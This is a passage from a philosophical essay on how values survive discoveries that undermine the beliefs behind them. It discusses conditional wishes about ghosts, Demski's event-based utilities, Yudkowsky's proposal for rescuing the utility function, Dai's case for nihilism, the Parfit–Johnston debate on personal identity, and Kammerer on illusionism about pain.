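Some linguists follow Strawson and say the sentence presupposes that the ghost exists. Schoubye argues that this view also has problems, and that we need a revised account of what phrases such as "the ghost" mean. But we can distinguish the two wishes without a complete theory of "the". Hans wants any ghost in his attic to be quiet, while Bao wants there to be happy ghosts. One commenter on the ghost example described a wish like Hans's, that ghosts should be happy if they exist, and pointed out that a person can have this wish while believing there are none.

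The following numbers represent the two kinds of wish:

| | Happy ghosts | No ghosts | Unhappy ghosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Let there be happy ghosts" | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| "If ghosts exist, let them be happy" | 0 | 0 | −5 |

Happy ghosts are 5 points better than unhappy ones under either wish, so two people who differed only in which wish they held would put the same effort into an offering while they believed in ghosts. If both thought there was a 1% chance that ghosts exist, both would value the offering at 0.05 points.

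Bao and a person with the conditional wish would disagree about using a machine that makes ghosts. If the ghosts had a 0.8 chance of being happy and a 0.2 chance of being unhappy, Bao would value using the machine at 0.8 × 5 = 4, while the other person would value it at 0.2 × (−5) = −1. Bao therefore has a reason to switch it on, just as the boy has a reason to bake a cake, while the other person has a reason to leave it off.

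Calling the conditional wish cancelled leaves open whether to use the machine. Chappell considers a utilitarian count that gives satisfied desires positive value, frustrated desires negative value and cancelled desires zero value. On that count, making a happy ghost looks like an improvement, because it would turn a cancelled desire into a satisfied one. One suggestion in the comments is that a person with a conditional desire might always prefer satisfaction to cancellation. But a child's wish for Santa to have a nice Christmas hardly seems to give anyone a reason to create Santa. To avoid implying that it does, we have to value happy ghosts and no ghosts equally, as in the table for the conditional wish.

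### Setting the number of gods to zero

Wei Dai argues that losing God is a mild change because it only sets the number of gods to zero. This argument depends on the believer's values already covering a world without God. If a utility function can take any number of gods as input, it can take zero, and its other inputs stay the same.

The objection to Ruthenis that a world without God makes no sense to a committed believer also works as a reply to Dai. Suppose someone believes that God made everything and keeps it in existence. If they remove God and keep their other beliefs, they get a world with no people or matter either. They never considered Dai's world of people and matter without God as a possibility.

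The right description depends on the believer. Someone who thinks of God as a powerful being who answers prayers can probably imagine being wrong, and would want their children to be healthy in a godless world too. Dai's argument works well for them, but badly for someone who can't say what would matter if there were no God.

Even a believer of the first kind might behave very differently after losing their belief. A reader of Dai's essay considered someone for whom no amount of any other good could make up for displeasing God. Almost every choice slightly changes the chance of displeasing God, so this person's other values rarely affect what they choose. Once they are certain that there is no God, their choices depend entirely on those other values, which they may have had little practice weighing against each other. If they are not quite certain, avoiding God's displeasure still comes first,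 because on this ranking even a one-in-a-billion chance of it outweighs everything else.

### Values attached to events

Demski had earlier proposed a different way of representing preferences in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020). The essay argues against what Demski calls *reductive utility*. On this view, a world is a complete description of the basic physical stuff, such as the position and momentum of every particle, and a utility function is a program that turns that description into a number. If Bao cares about ghosts, his program must detect ghosts from a description of particles.

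The program also has to finish running. Demski imagines a button that is worth 10 to you if you ever press it and −10 if you never do. A program can check each day until it finds one on which you press the button, but if you never press it, the program will run forever. A ghost detector searching an endless world with no ghosts would also never return an answer, even if its designer had defined "ghost" perfectly.

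Demski's alternative draws on work by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, and assigns values to *events*. An event is anything the agent can have beliefs about, such as "I leave rice at the shrine" or "there are no ghosts", and it need not be a set of complete worlds. Tables have the same standing as quarks, because the agent infers both from experience. The values must fit together, so that the value of an event is the average of the values of the different ways it could happen, weighted by their probabilities. For Bao, this means that

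V(rice) = P(ghosts | rice) × V(rice and ghosts) + P(no ghosts | rice) × V(rice and no ghosts)

If leaving rice is worth W + 5 when there are ghosts and W when there are none, and the chance of ghosts is 1%, then V(rice) is W + 0.05. The offering adds 0.05, as before, but Bao can work this out without searching the universe. He can also lower the figure gradually as he becomes more doubtful.

This approach makes a change of world model less disruptive. An agent that learns particle physics can start considering events involving particles without deleting the events involving coins. Bao can likewise have a view about a world without ghosts before he knows whether he lives in one. But the averaging rule doesn't determine what that view should be. Both wishes in the table satisfy it, so Bao can count the absence of ghosts as a loss while someone else doesn't mind it.

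In a critical review published with the essay, the reviewer accepts that changes of world model are a real problem for utility functions, but concludes that the proposal only hints at a solution. The reviewer wants Demski to specify the language in which an agent describes events, and how the agent changes the values of those events in response to what it observes. The reviewer also constructs a version of the button example in which no program can compute the probability that anyone ever presses the button, so switching from worlds to events does not always avoid the endless search.

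The averaging rule also places no limits on the value of an event whose probability is zero. While Bao thinks there is a 1% chance that ghosts exist, the value he places on their happiness affects what he does. If he became certain that there were none, he could assign their happiness any value without breaking the rule. He may never become certain, since ghosts are hard to rule out entirely. But if someone who values uncaused free choice became certain that the idea is contradictory, the rule would not determine how much its absence matters, and they would have to decide that some other way.

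## Yudkowsky's proposal to rescue the utility function

In *Rescuing the utility function*, an essay on the website Arbital, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes that if X turns out to consist of Y, then by default people should feel about Y the way they felt about X, and Y should replace X in the utility function. The proposal resembles the requirement traditionally called "saving the phenomena", that a new theory must account for the ordinary observations people had already made. For example, when astronomers concluded that the Earth goes round the Sun, they still had to explain why the Sun seems to rise every morning.

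Yudkowsky offers this as a default norm that other considerations can override, not as a description of what people do. The essay supports a larger theory, extrapolated volition, according to which what people should do depends on what they would want if they knew all the facts. That theory needs an account of what happens to a want when the person learns that its object isn't what they thought it was.

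### Warmth and moving particles

Yudkowsky asks us to suppose that people valued warmth for its own sake. They would want the world outside them to be warm, just as they want their friends to be happy and not just to believe their friends are happy. Scientists then suggest that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Someone who values warmth pictures tiny objects bumping into one another, gets no pleasant feeling from the picture, and decides the scientists must be wrong. Later the scientists prove they were right.

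Yudkowsky recommends that this person conclude that warm water is as warm as ever and that they have learned what its warmth consists of. He calls this response a rescue. The person might instead despair, because the water now seems to contain nothing but particles, none of them warm, and the feeling of warmth seems to be an illusion that the particles produce through the nerves.

He starts by explaining why the picture of particles gave the person no pleasure. Human emotions respond to a built-in picture of the world, in which warmth is a basic quality, and don't automatically respond to a picture learned from physics. We should therefore expect the feeling to be missing whether or not the water is warm, so its absence is no evidence that anything valuable has been lost.

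Yudkowsky then argues that "there is really no such thing as heat" mixes up the claim that heat is not a basic ingredient of the universe with the claim that only a basic ingredient could be worth valuing. Physicists have established the first claim, but no experiment could establish the second. People who despair have accepted both, perhaps without noticing. Yudkowsky finds the second claim strange because nobody had any reason to expect the lowest level of physics to match the human brain's built-in picture of the world.

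Since people can't rewire their emotions, Yudkowsky advises them to imagine a sensation of warmth whenever they imagine fast-moving particles. He denies that this is self-deception, because warmth is the motion of the particles. Nobody feels cheated on learning that a sock is woven thread, since it is easy to see how threads make up a sock. Heat takes more effort to picture, but one can imagine fast particles passing their speed to slow ones, just as heat flows from hot things to cold ones.

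It is much harder to picture how happiness could consist of neurons firing, and the same advice might feel like an arbitrary rule in that case. Yudkowsky thinks the argument holds no matter how hard the connection is to picture. But the argument requires the connection to be real. Physicists have worked out in detail how moving particles account for heat, whereas some philosophers deny that brain activity fully accounts for conscious experience.

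The default rule is easy to state mathematically. Let *s* be a complete description of the particles, and let *h*(*s*) be the amount of heat in that state. If U was the person's old utility function for heat, the new one is

U′(*s*) = U(*h*(*s*))

The new function takes particles as input but ranks everything as before. Someone who preferred a warm summer to a cold winter still does. Yudkowsky counts this in the rule's favour, since he doesn't think moral philosophy is supposed to be surprising.

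Suppose people had always valued the "heat" of fireplaces and the "heat" of chilli peppers as a single thing. The default rule for rescuing this value would apply it to both of the underlying physical processes. But learning how different the processes are might lead people to care about only one of them, and the rule doesn't settle which response is better.

Yudkowsky doubts that anyone values warmth in this way. He chose the example because the physics is easy to follow, but he is mainly concerned with values that are harder to fit to the physical world. For example, people may wonder how anyone can be responsible for a choice that has earlier causes, or how any act can be right if rightness is not a basic property of the universe. They may also wonder what it means to give someone what they want when experiments show that the person's preferences are inconsistent.

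### Why consistency cannot settle the matter

Yudkowsky compares three agents. A *confused* agent has ordinary feelings about warmth but has learned about the particles and doesn't know what to make of them. An *indifferent* agent has no feelings about warmth and doesn't want to have any. A *particle-valuing* agent feels about moving particles the way people feel about warmth.

The confused agent wants to resolve the tension and could do so by becoming like either of the others. Both are consistent and neither wants to change, so wanting to be consistent gives the confused agent no reason to prefer one over the other.

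So Yudkowsky appeals to the feelings the confused agent already has. He thinks that most people, before adopting any explicit rule, will find it unappealing to end up with a utility function that is zero everywhere. This appeal would not persuade the indifferent agent, any more than an argument for making paperclips would persuade a human. But arguments for indifference would also fail to persuade the particle-valuing agent, so the indifferent agent's resistance gives the confused agent no reason to copy it.

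People can't fully become either of these agents. Someone who decides that warmth is worthless still has the old feelings, and may one day "snap out of it". Yudkowsky thinks this is perhaps lucky. Gillis goes further in *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises* (2016) and suggests that people survive ontological crises because their values are imprecise. The coin-collecting robot crashed because its utility function contained everything it cared about, and it had no vaguer feelings about coins to consult.

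Yudkowsky's comparison leaves out an agent that still wants heat to be a basic ingredient of the universe and regrets that it isn't. This agent is consistent, and it isn't indifferent, because it would welcome basic heat if anyone could produce some. It seems foolish in the warmth example because it regrets the absence of heat even though it has a hot bath beside it. Bao is the same kind of agent. He gives a world with happy ghosts 5 points more than a world with none, but he doesn't seem foolish, because nothing in his world can replace ghosts the way the bath's warmth can replace basic heat.

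Yudkowsky also suggests asking what you would have valued if you had grown up knowing the truth and nobody had told you to panic about it. A child who learns early that heat is moving particles will probably grow up liking warm rooms. But a child who grows up in Bao's family without believing in ghosts probably won't wish for ghosts to be happy. That child might tend the shrine in memory of the dead, or might seldom think about them. The answer depends on how much of Bao's upbringing we keep when we remove the belief, and Yudkowsky doesn't say how to decide that.

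### Rewinding past a mistaken theory

A person can also rescue the wrong thing. Scientists once explained heat as a fluid called caloric. Suppose someone who loves warmth accepts this theory and comes to believe that caloric makes warm things good. When they learn that caloric doesn't exist, they could start valuing whatever most resembles it, which Yudkowsky suggests might be electricity. Their new value would fit the old theory quite well, but it would no longer have much to do with why they loved warmth.

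Yudkowsky thinks they should give up the theory and keep the feeling. They liked warmth before they had heard of caloric, and they can attach that liking to moving particles instead. *Rewinding* means going back to the feeling that came before a mistaken theory and attaching that feeling to the corrected world model.

His more serious example is a believer in divine command theory, the view that to be good is to be what God wants. If this person comes to think there is no God, they have three options. They can despair over God's absence. They can find the nearest thing to a God and obey that. Or they can return to the feelings they had before they adopted the theory and use those feelings to work out what to do in a world without God.

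All three options are consistent. Yudkowsky expects a confused person to prefer either kind of rescue to despair, and to prefer rewinding to looking for a substitute God. The person would have to distort divine command theory badly to make it fit the world, because the theory depends so heavily on a false belief. Their feelings about kindness and cruelty would need much less adjustment.

A reader of Dai's essay about the robot proposed keeping the theory without finding a substitute, by doing what God *would* want if God existed. The reader thought this no more incoherent than taking any other fictional character as a role model. It would also disrupt a former believer's life less than obeying a powerful stranger. But with no God to consult, the former believer would have to rely on scripture, whose authority came from the belief they have given up, or on their own idea of God. Their feelings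 about kindness and cruelty probably shaped that idea a good deal, and if so, they would be rewinding to those feelings without admitting it.

Rewinding makes less sense when a theory did not come from a factual mistake. Yudkowsky imagines Alice, who believes that property should change hands only by consent. Her parents told her, correctly, that East Germany's economy did worse than West Germany's, and she combined this with ordinary feelings about ownership and deserving a reward for effort. Then she learns that property consists of atoms, and that her own body constantly exchanges oxygen and carbon dioxide with an atmosphere that belongs to everyone. She begins to wonder whether anyone can own an atom.

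Alice could give up on ownership, or go back to her feelings about reward and start again. But she could also decide that people can own atoms, and not worry much about the ones she breathes out. This keeps her whole theory, including the connections between its parts. Yudkowsky doesn't think it's obvious that she would prefer to go back and start again, especially since her present feelings have coexisted with the theory for years.

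Some values have rested on a false belief from the start, so there are no earlier values to return to. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who are born with the sense that their Hive Queen knows everything and that whatever she commands is right. When they begin to suspect that she doesn't know everything, they could decide that a queen's commands are valid as long as she knows a great deal, or they could try to build a queen who knows as much as possible. Yudkowsky adds that they would more likely just ask the Hive Queen what to do.

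Finding the nearest thing to an all-knowing queen is a reasonable response for the aliens, but finding the nearest thing to God is a poor one for the divine command theorist. Yudkowsky explains this by saying that the aliens were born with their attachment, while the theorist acquired an explicit belief. But many human feelings are neither inborn nor explicit beliefs. In Allport's example, a mother first looks after her baby partly because she hopes he will support her in old age. She comes to love him, and the hope proves false. Her love grew out of behaviour that rested partly on a mistake, so if she went back to what she felt before the mistake, she would have no affection for the child.

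Yudkowsky recommends rewinding only past explicit theories, so he doesn't have to tell her to give up her love. Bao's concern for the ghosts is harder to classify. He may have loved his grandparents when they were alive and then extended that love to their ghosts, in which case he can rewind to that love. But if he learned about the ghosts as a small child and came to care about ancestors he had never met, the belief came before the feeling. Rewinding past the belief would then take him to a time when he didn't care about them.

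### Which theories to keep

Many moral theories that people hold are less badly mistaken than divine command theory but contain more factual error than Alice's. Yudkowsky lists three possible policies for them. One is to keep every explicit theory that can be rescued without an enormous stretch. Another is to distrust theories that people reached through fragile reasoning, even when they would be easy to rescue. The most drastic is to keep only the feelings and intuitions that came before any theory.

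Yudkowsky gives two arguments for keeping theories, both about the person whose values are at stake. First, most of what seemed right to Alice before a rescue should still seem right to her afterward, unless the rescue has corrected a definite error. Second, if someone set out to help Alice and began by discarding cherished beliefs that were not factually wrong, she might reasonably deny that this was help.

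The argument against preserving people's moral theories is that people are very bad at building them. Yudkowsky thinks that most of today's theories are incoherent, evil or both, and that people often choose a principle to show support for a group they admire. Trying to preserve all of these theories at once would probably not produce a coherent set of values.

But relying on intuition alone is also dangerous. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers the policy of ignoring moral theory and doing whatever seems reasonable in each case, and notes the objection that slaveholders could have said the same. Yudkowsky has a similar worry. Babies aren't born believing that all sapient beings should have rights, and he thinks people may have arrived at this principle partly through factual mistakes, such as the belief that God created all souls equal. In his view, Christian theology seems to have helped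 bring about opposition to slavery.

This example is a serious problem for rewinding. Someone who believes in equal rights because God gave everyone an equal soul has a theory that rests on the same kind of mistake as divine command theory. If they go back to their earlier feelings, they may find sympathy for their family and neighbours but little for strangers. They could work their way back to equal rights from there, but nothing guarantees it. The advice that seemed sensible for caloric could lead them to discard one of their best beliefs.

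Yudkowsky considers choosing between the policies by their results. Reasoning from feelings and true facts alone might produce someone selfish and angry, or preserving people's theories might produce a mess of claims about who is going to hell. Nobody can work this out in advance, so he suggests letting one person look at the outcome and reject it if it is horrifying. But he notes that the ancient Greeks might have rejected the future out of horror at how little people would value a glorious death in battle. He leaves open where to draw the line.

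### Things that are simply absent

Most of Yudkowsky's examples concern things that exist but are made of parts. The default rule has a clear meaning for them because the amount of heat, *h*(*s*), depends on how the particles are arranged. If we let *g*(*s*) be the contentment of Bao's ghosts, it is 0 for every arrangement of particles that contains no ghosts. Bao's translated utility then reduces to W(*s*), his family's welfare, just as it did when he first learned the truth. The translation is accurate, but it rescues nothing because no Y replaces the ghosts.

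Another reader of Dai's essay suggested a general recipe that might seem to avoid this. One process turns the state of the world into a person's mental picture of it, and another turns that picture into a judgement of how good things are. Joining the two gives a process that goes directly from the world to a judgement, whatever the world turns out to consist of. But as far as ghosts are concerned, the states that score highest for Bao are those in which his mental picture contains happy ghosts, which means he is misinformed. If he took the recipe literally, he would have a reason to forget what he had learned, even though he wanted happy ghosts rather than a belief in them.

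Yudkowsky's main argument for the rule is also weaker here. Valuing nothing at all may well be unappealing, but if Bao stopped caring about the ghosts, he would lose only one term of his utility function. He would still value his family and could still choose between a doctor and a day's work. The argument is much stronger for happiness or rightness, because so many other values depend on them.

Two of Yudkowsky's own examples, caloric and the theorist's God, do involve things that don't exist. The warmth that caloric was meant to explain is real, though, and people can still value it. The contentment of Bao's ghosts was likewise meant to explain good harvests and untroubled dreams, which are also real and have ordinary causes. But Bao didn't value the ghosts for the sake of the harvest, so transferring his concern for them to rainfall would be like transferring a love of warmth to electricity.

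The remaining option is rewinding, which can help Bao only if he had an earlier feeling that he still recognises as his. Arbital introduces extrapolated volition with the question of whether you should bring lemonade to someone who asks for orange juice when you know there is no orange juice in the fridge. The answer depends on whether they were thirsty or wanted orange juice in particular, and the default rule doesn't help you find that out. It also doesn't help you choose between lemonade and apple juice, which requires criteria for replacements.

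Sometimes people don't need to rescue a value, because they can keep using a faulty concept where it works. One option in *three responses to incorrect folk ontologies*, an essay about concepts that don't match the world, is to use such a concept only where it reasonably applies, while recognising that it is fundamentally unreal. A commenter on the essay distrusted any attempt to extend human preferences to very strange situations, and wanted a future AI to keep people's surroundings good and mostly normal so that many preferences would never need rescuing.

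This works well for everyday objects. A person can keep using the concept of a coin without asking which arrangements of particles count as coins, and will run into trouble only in very unusual circumstances. But Bao was already in normal circumstances when he learned that there were no ghosts. He could keep speaking to his ancestors at the shrine as a way of remembering them, but it would never be correct to say that they were happy.

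### Dai's case for taking nihilism seriously

Wei Dai doubts that a principled rescue is possible even for things that do exist. In the essay about the robot, Dai argues that evolution put human world models together piecemeal, so there may be no natural way to translate values from them into physical terms. Many people also dislike moral arbitrariness and would reject a translation that seemed arbitrary. If every available translation seems that way, they may have legitimate grounds for feeling that nothing matters. Dai asks why we should be confident that humans can do much better than the robot, which crashed.

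In the discussion that followed, Dai pointed out that nobody has given exact physical conditions even for "there are apples on the table". A marble apple might count, or one in a virtual reality. Usually it doesn't matter what we call such things. But if "pain" appears in someone's utility function, the borderline cases affect what they should do, such as how to treat an animal or a fetus.

One reader replied that the difficulty is having too many solutions. If the only requirement is that the robot keep collecting change in an ordinary house, many translations will work, and adding requirements is unlikely to eliminate all of them. This is probably right, but it doesn't answer the complaint about arbitrariness, because Dai was worried about having many acceptable translations and no reason to prefer any of them.

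*An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* contains a better reply. If Demski is right that preferences need not be a function of physical states, people can value the absence of pain without first finding a formula for pain in terms of particles. They would still have to decide borderline cases, but the lack of a formula would not by itself show that their values were empty.

Dai's *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* sets out several possibilities without committing to any. One is that there are facts about how to turn confused feelings into orderly preferences, including how to handle an ontological crisis. Dai finds this plausible because it would be odd if there were facts about what is rational but none about how to become rational. Another is that there are no such facts, but each person who reflects for long enough will settle on one set of values, which they can reasonably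 call their own. In a less comfortable version of this, the values a person settles on depend on the order in which they meet the arguments, or on something as incidental as whether they had a cup of coffee first.

Dai places Yudkowsky's view near the first of these possibilities, or perhaps the second. The argument in the Arbital essay requires at least the second, because it relies on what a confused person finds appealing. If drinking coffee could change that, the same person might choose the rescue one day and indifference the next, and Yudkowsky could not say that either choice was a mistake.

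Nihilism also differs from the despair in Yudkowsky's examples. In *If Nothing Matters*, the philosopher Guy Kahane retells a story about a Swiss student who, while a guest of Richard Hare, concluded from reading Camus that nothing matters. Hare told the student that we use the word "matters" to express concern, and got him to admit that he was concerned about many things. According to Hare, that ended the student's crisis.

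Kahane thinks this was too quick. If things can matter only objectively, regardless of what anyone cares about, and nothing matters objectively, then nothing matters and the student was right. Each premise has able defenders, though few philosophers accept both, and Kahane thinks nihilism is fairly likely to be true. As he defines it, nihilism implies that nobody has a reason to do, want or feel anything, including despair. A consistent nihilist would therefore not think that God's absence called for despair. Someone who mourns God still treats that absence as bad. But Kahane also argues that people who sincerely came to believe nihilism would be very unlikely to go on as before.

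Yudkowsky's reply to the despairing lover of warmth doesn't refute this argument. He could say that "only basic heat is valuable" was an unnecessary extra demand, but the claim that things matter only if they matter objectively is meant to describe what "matters" already means. Yudkowsky denies that ordinary people's feelings contain any such requirement. He thinks a hunter-gatherer who has never debated the subject isn't committed to rightness being a basic property of the universe, and wouldn't be disappointed to learn that it isn't. This is a plausible claim about human psychology, but he offers no evidence for it.

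### The charge of circularity

Yudkowsky says that people *should* rescue their values. But he counts "should" among the concepts that need rescuing, because many people feel that it refers to a basic property that physics doesn't contain. He therefore seems to rely on the concept before showing that anyone is entitled to keep it.

Yudkowsky accepts that one could call this circular, but prefers to call it self-consistent. A confused person has a rough sense of what they should do, and by that standard it seems better to repair "should" than to throw it away. If they then ask the same question using the repaired concept, they get the same answer. He adds that the argument had to start from somewhere unsettled, since a person with firm foundations would have no confusion to resolve.

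This is a fair defence against the charge that the proposal undermines itself, but it gives no independent support to the rescue. Someone who had stopped using "should" altogether would be just as consistent and would see nothing to repair, so the case for the rescue rests entirely on the initial intuition. Yudkowsky seems to recognise this, since he advises people to keep checking the new theory against their original feelings and to abandon it if it turns out to have serious problems. However, the check is only as reliable as those feelings, and Alice's example suggests that holding a theory for years may change them.

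## Does the value depend on the false picture?

Yudkowsky's proposal is about repairing a value after a discovery, but many values don't need repair. A value needs it only if the false picture justified the value. Until the eighteenth century, almost everyone believed that water was an element. When chemists found that it was a compound, thirsty people went on wanting it, because that belief had never been their reason for wanting it.

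The neighbour's medicine suggests a way to find out. Once it was available, nobody needed the offerings to help a sick child, and the neighbour could see who still made them. We can similarly imagine a case in which a valued thing lacks only the part that the discovery removes, and ask whether the person would still care about it. Philosophers have constructed such cases for survival and pain, which matter to almost everyone and which some philosophers think almost everyone misunderstands.

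### A self over and above body and mind

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) argues that most people have a false picture of what they are. On his *reductionist* view, a person's existence consists in the existence of a body and a series of thoughts, experiences and other events. Someone tomorrow will be you if the right physical or psychological continuities connect the two of you. Non-reductionists believe that identity is a further fact beyond these continuities, which a soul could provide. Parfit thinks that souls might have existed but that we have no good evidence for them, so the further fact, like ghosts, is possible but doesn't exist.

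People have a special concern for their own futures, and dread their own pain in a way they can't dread a stranger's. The *extreme claim* is that if there is no further fact, they have no reason for this concern. The *moderate claim* is that psychological connectedness and continuity still give them a reason. Two people are connected if there are direct links between them, as when one remembers what the other did or carries out what the other intended. They are continuous if overlapping chains of such links join them, even if no single link does.

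Parfit tests the concern by imagining that surgeons transplant the two halves of his brain into two new bodies. Both of the people who wake up have his memories, character and plans. Suppose there are further facts about identity, and neither of these people is Parfit. Each has everything that ordinary survival would have given him except the further fact. He might want one of them to live, so that someone could finish his book. But if he learned that this person would be in great pain, he could say he had no special reason to care, because the pain would not be his. Parfit accepts that a non-reductionist could plausibly say this. Someone who says it and then becomes a reductionist no longer believes in the only thing they thought made their own future special.

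Parfit once tried to argue such a person out of the extreme claim by comparing the further fact to the sun and the continuities to a daytime moon. After sunset, the moon may be brighter than everything else in the sky. He later withdrew this argument because a bright moon doesn't turn night into day. Continuity may be the best thing left without being good enough to justify special concern. Any attempt to save a value by finding the closest remaining thing has the same weakness.

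He also rejects an argument from love. People seem to have reasons to care specially about their children, and those reasons don't involve the further fact. But a defender of the extreme claim can ask why anyone should care specially about a child's future either, if there is no such fact. Parents also can't anticipate a child's pain as they anticipate their own, and perhaps only the further fact could justify anticipation.

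Comparing survival with copying doesn't settle how much either is worth. Suppose a machine destroys your body and builds an exact replica on Mars. If there is no further fact, ordinary survival is no better than this. You could conclude that replication is as good as survival, or that survival is as bad as replication.

Parfit concludes that both claims are defensible and knows of no argument that refutes either. His view of the self doesn't establish the extreme claim without the extra premise that only a further fact could give anyone a reason for special concern. Despair over warmth rests on a similar premise, that only a basic ingredient of the universe could be worth valuing.

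People can't settle this by checking whether they still feel the concern. Parfit became less concerned about his future when he became a reductionist, but he would still have been greatly distressed to learn that he would be in great pain. He thinks we should expect this on any view, because animals that didn't care about their own futures would have been more likely to die before reproducing. Researchers have also found a strong fear of death among Buddhist monks who deny that there is a lasting self. If evolution would have given us the concern whether or not we had a reason for it, the fact that we all have it is no evidence that we have a reason for it.

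On the moderate claim, the value moves to a new object and changes in the process. Identity is all or nothing, but connectedness comes in degrees and usually weakens over time. Parfit thinks that both connectedness and continuity matter, though not in any exact proportion. Suppose for illustration that each accounts for half of your concern, and that both are at their maximum of 1 between you now and you tomorrow. If continuity is still 1 in forty years but connectedness has fallen to 0.2, your concern for yourself then has a weight of

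(0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.6

You would prefer 15 units of pain in forty years to 10 units tomorrow, because the 15 count as only 9. On the traditional self-interest theory, it is irrational to postpone an ordeal if doing so makes the ordeal worse. Parfit argues that caring less about the later pain can't be irrational, since one of your reasons for caring is weaker. Unlike Yudkowsky's default rule for warmth, this replacement changes some rankings.

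### Concern without a theory

In *Human Concerns without Superlative Selves* (1997), Mark Johnston argues that our everyday concern for ourselves, our friends and our family never depended on a belief in souls or further facts. His general view, *minimalism*, is that people who take part in a practice may form a metaphysical picture of it, but the practice doesn't depend on that picture being true. We care about certain people, including ourselves, for their own sake, and Johnston sees no need to derive this concern from anything deeper.

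In *The Unimportance of Identity*, Parfit uses imagined operations to argue that people do hold the false belief. Surgeons replace some proportion of a patient's cells with exact duplicates. If they replace none, the patient wakes up. If they replace all of them, many people would say that the patient has died and a replica has woken up. Most people feel that there must be a yes-or-no answer for every case in between. But then there would be a point at which replacing just a few more cells made the difference between life and death, and nobody could discover where it was, because everyone who woke up would believe they were the patient. Parfit thinks this feeling shows that people believe in something like a soul, even if they would deny believing in it.

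Johnston questions how much we can learn from such reactions. In an interview with the Oxford Review of Books, he said that people rely on generalisations that work in ordinary cases when they use "same person", not on conditions that cover every possible case. A strong intuition about a teletransporter may therefore be a poor guide to what the concept requires. Even if Parfit is right about what people believe, he must still show that their concern depends on those beliefs. In *A Response* (1987), Parfit claims only that giving up these beliefs "might affect some of our emotions and moral principles".

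In *The Unimportance of Identity*, Parfit tries to show that identity isn't what matters, whatever people have believed about it. Johnston named this the *argument from below*:

1. Being the same person over time amounts to nothing more than some physical and psychological facts.
2. When a fact amounts to nothing more than some others, any rational or moral importance must belong to those others.
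3. So identity itself has no such importance, and only the underlying facts can matter.

Johnston replies with an *argument from above*. Even if the lower-level facts don't matter in themselves, they matter because of what they add up to. If survival matters, so do the facts that make it true that someone has survived.

Two of Parfit's examples challenge this reply. Suppose a patient will never regain consciousness but still has a beating heart. If the heartbeat has no value in itself, Parfit doesn't see how it could become valuable just because it makes the word "alive" apply to the patient. In the other example, surgeons must replace every cell in your brain. They can remove and replace a hundredth of it at a time, or take out all the old parts before inserting the new ones. You end up with the same new cells either way. On one common view of identity, you survive the first procedure but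 die in the second. Parfit finds it hard to believe that the order of the steps could matter so much.

Johnston objected that if physicalism is true, the argument from below implies that nothing matters. Every fact would consist in facts about particles, and facts about particles don't matter in themselves. Johnston took this as a reason to reject the argument, not as a proof of nihilism.

Parfit replied that he had a closer relation in mind. If you know that several trees are growing together on a hill and you understand the word "copse", you can work out that there is a copse without learning anything more about the hill. Parfit thinks identity is related to the continuities in this way. But someone who knew how every particle in your body was moving, and understood the relevant concepts, still could not work out all the relevant facts about you. This reply saves the argument by limiting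 it to relations as close as the one between the trees and the copse. Nobody could have worked out from the meaning of "warm" that warmth was moving particles, so the argument gives us no reason to stop valuing warmth.

The argument from below also does not rule out the extreme claim, because it shows at most that only the continuities could matter, not that they do. Richard Swinburne, who believes in the further fact, thinks that the continuities have no value in themselves. Anyone who accepts both that view and the argument from below has to accept the extreme claim. Parfit avoids this conclusion by saying that the continuities do matter. In *Experiences, Subjects, and Conceptual Schemes*, he claims that they can have some of the importance people attributed to identity. Johnston avoids it by saying that survival matters whatever it consists in. He allows that someone about to divide could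 reasonably extend their self-concern to both of the resulting people, but he regards this as a sensible response to a strange case, not as proof that identity never mattered.

Johnston's position is more convincing about ordinary life, where identity and continuity coincide and nobody has to choose between them, while Parfit's is more convincing about the surgeons. But minimalism is a claim about particular practices, and even Johnston did not always separate metaphysics from concern. According to *Review of Mark Johnston, Surviving Death*, he argued in his 2010 book that selves do not exist and that extremely good people literally survive death by living on in the rest of humanity.

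He has also argued that there are no *personites*, which would be like people but shorter-lived, such as the part of you that ends next December. If personites existed and had the same moral status as people, then undergoing painful treatment now for the sake of your health next year would impose pain on beings that never enjoyed the benefit. *Johnston versus Johnston* (Kowalczyk 2022) draws on the earlier debate with Parfit to argue that we could have a plausible ethics even if personites existed.

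### Pain without the feeling

Illusionists about consciousness believe that the felt quality of experience (*phenomenal consciousness*) only seems to exist. They think that when you jam your finger in a door, you enter a real brain state that introspection misrepresents as having a felt quality. They call this state *quasi-phenomenal* pain. The philosopher Galen Strawson has complained that if they are right, nobody has ever really suffered.

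Kammerer, himself an illusionist, takes the problem seriously in *The normative challenge for illusionist views of consciousness*. He asks us to imagine Piotr, who wakes every night to an hour of the worst pain imaginable. Piotr can't move or speak, and by morning he has forgotten everything. The pain leaves no trauma and doesn't affect his behaviour, yet his situation seems terrible, apparently because of how it feels.

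Kammerer thinks this supports a thesis he calls *Phenomenal Value*, that some ordinary felt qualities make a situation good or bad in themselves, or would if they existed. An illusionist can accept this, just as someone who doesn't believe in dragons can agree that a dragon would be frightening. A stronger thesis, *Exclusive Phenomenal Value*, adds that no other property found in the world makes anything good or bad in itself. An illusionist who accepts it must conclude that nothing has value.

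To test the stronger thesis, Kammerer imagines Zombie Piotr, who has the same brain activity and behaviour as Piotr but no felt experience. If we define judging and wanting by what these states do, not by how they feel, then at night Zombie Piotr judges that everything is awful and desperately wants his condition to stop. Kammerer has some sympathy for him, so he rejects the stronger thesis, but he finds Zombie Piotr's night less bad than Piotr's. Kammerer also imagines Andrei, who has the same brain activity as Piotr but feels only bliss, and he can't believe that Andrei is as badly off as Piotr.

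By this test, concern about pain depends at least partly on the picture that illusionists reject. Kammerer therefore favours the moderate position that pain is bad, but not as bad as we thought. He suggests that what is still bad about pain is best explained by the person's dislike of their state or desire for it to stop, rather than by a felt quality.

Whether this affects what anyone should do depends on what else they value. If you care only about pain, you rank outcomes the same way even if all pain is half as bad as you thought. But suppose you judge a world by the knowledge it contains minus the pain. An experiment that produces 6 units of knowledge and 10 units of pain makes the world worse by 4. If pain is only half as bad, the same experiment makes the world better by 1. Kammerer accepts that torture and factory farming might also turn out to be less bad than we thought.

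Appealing to desires raises another problem. Most people think that conscious pain matters far more than any unconscious pain that might occur under anaesthetic. If frustrated desires make pain bad, and unconscious pain frustrates desires too, it is hard to explain why the difference should be so large.

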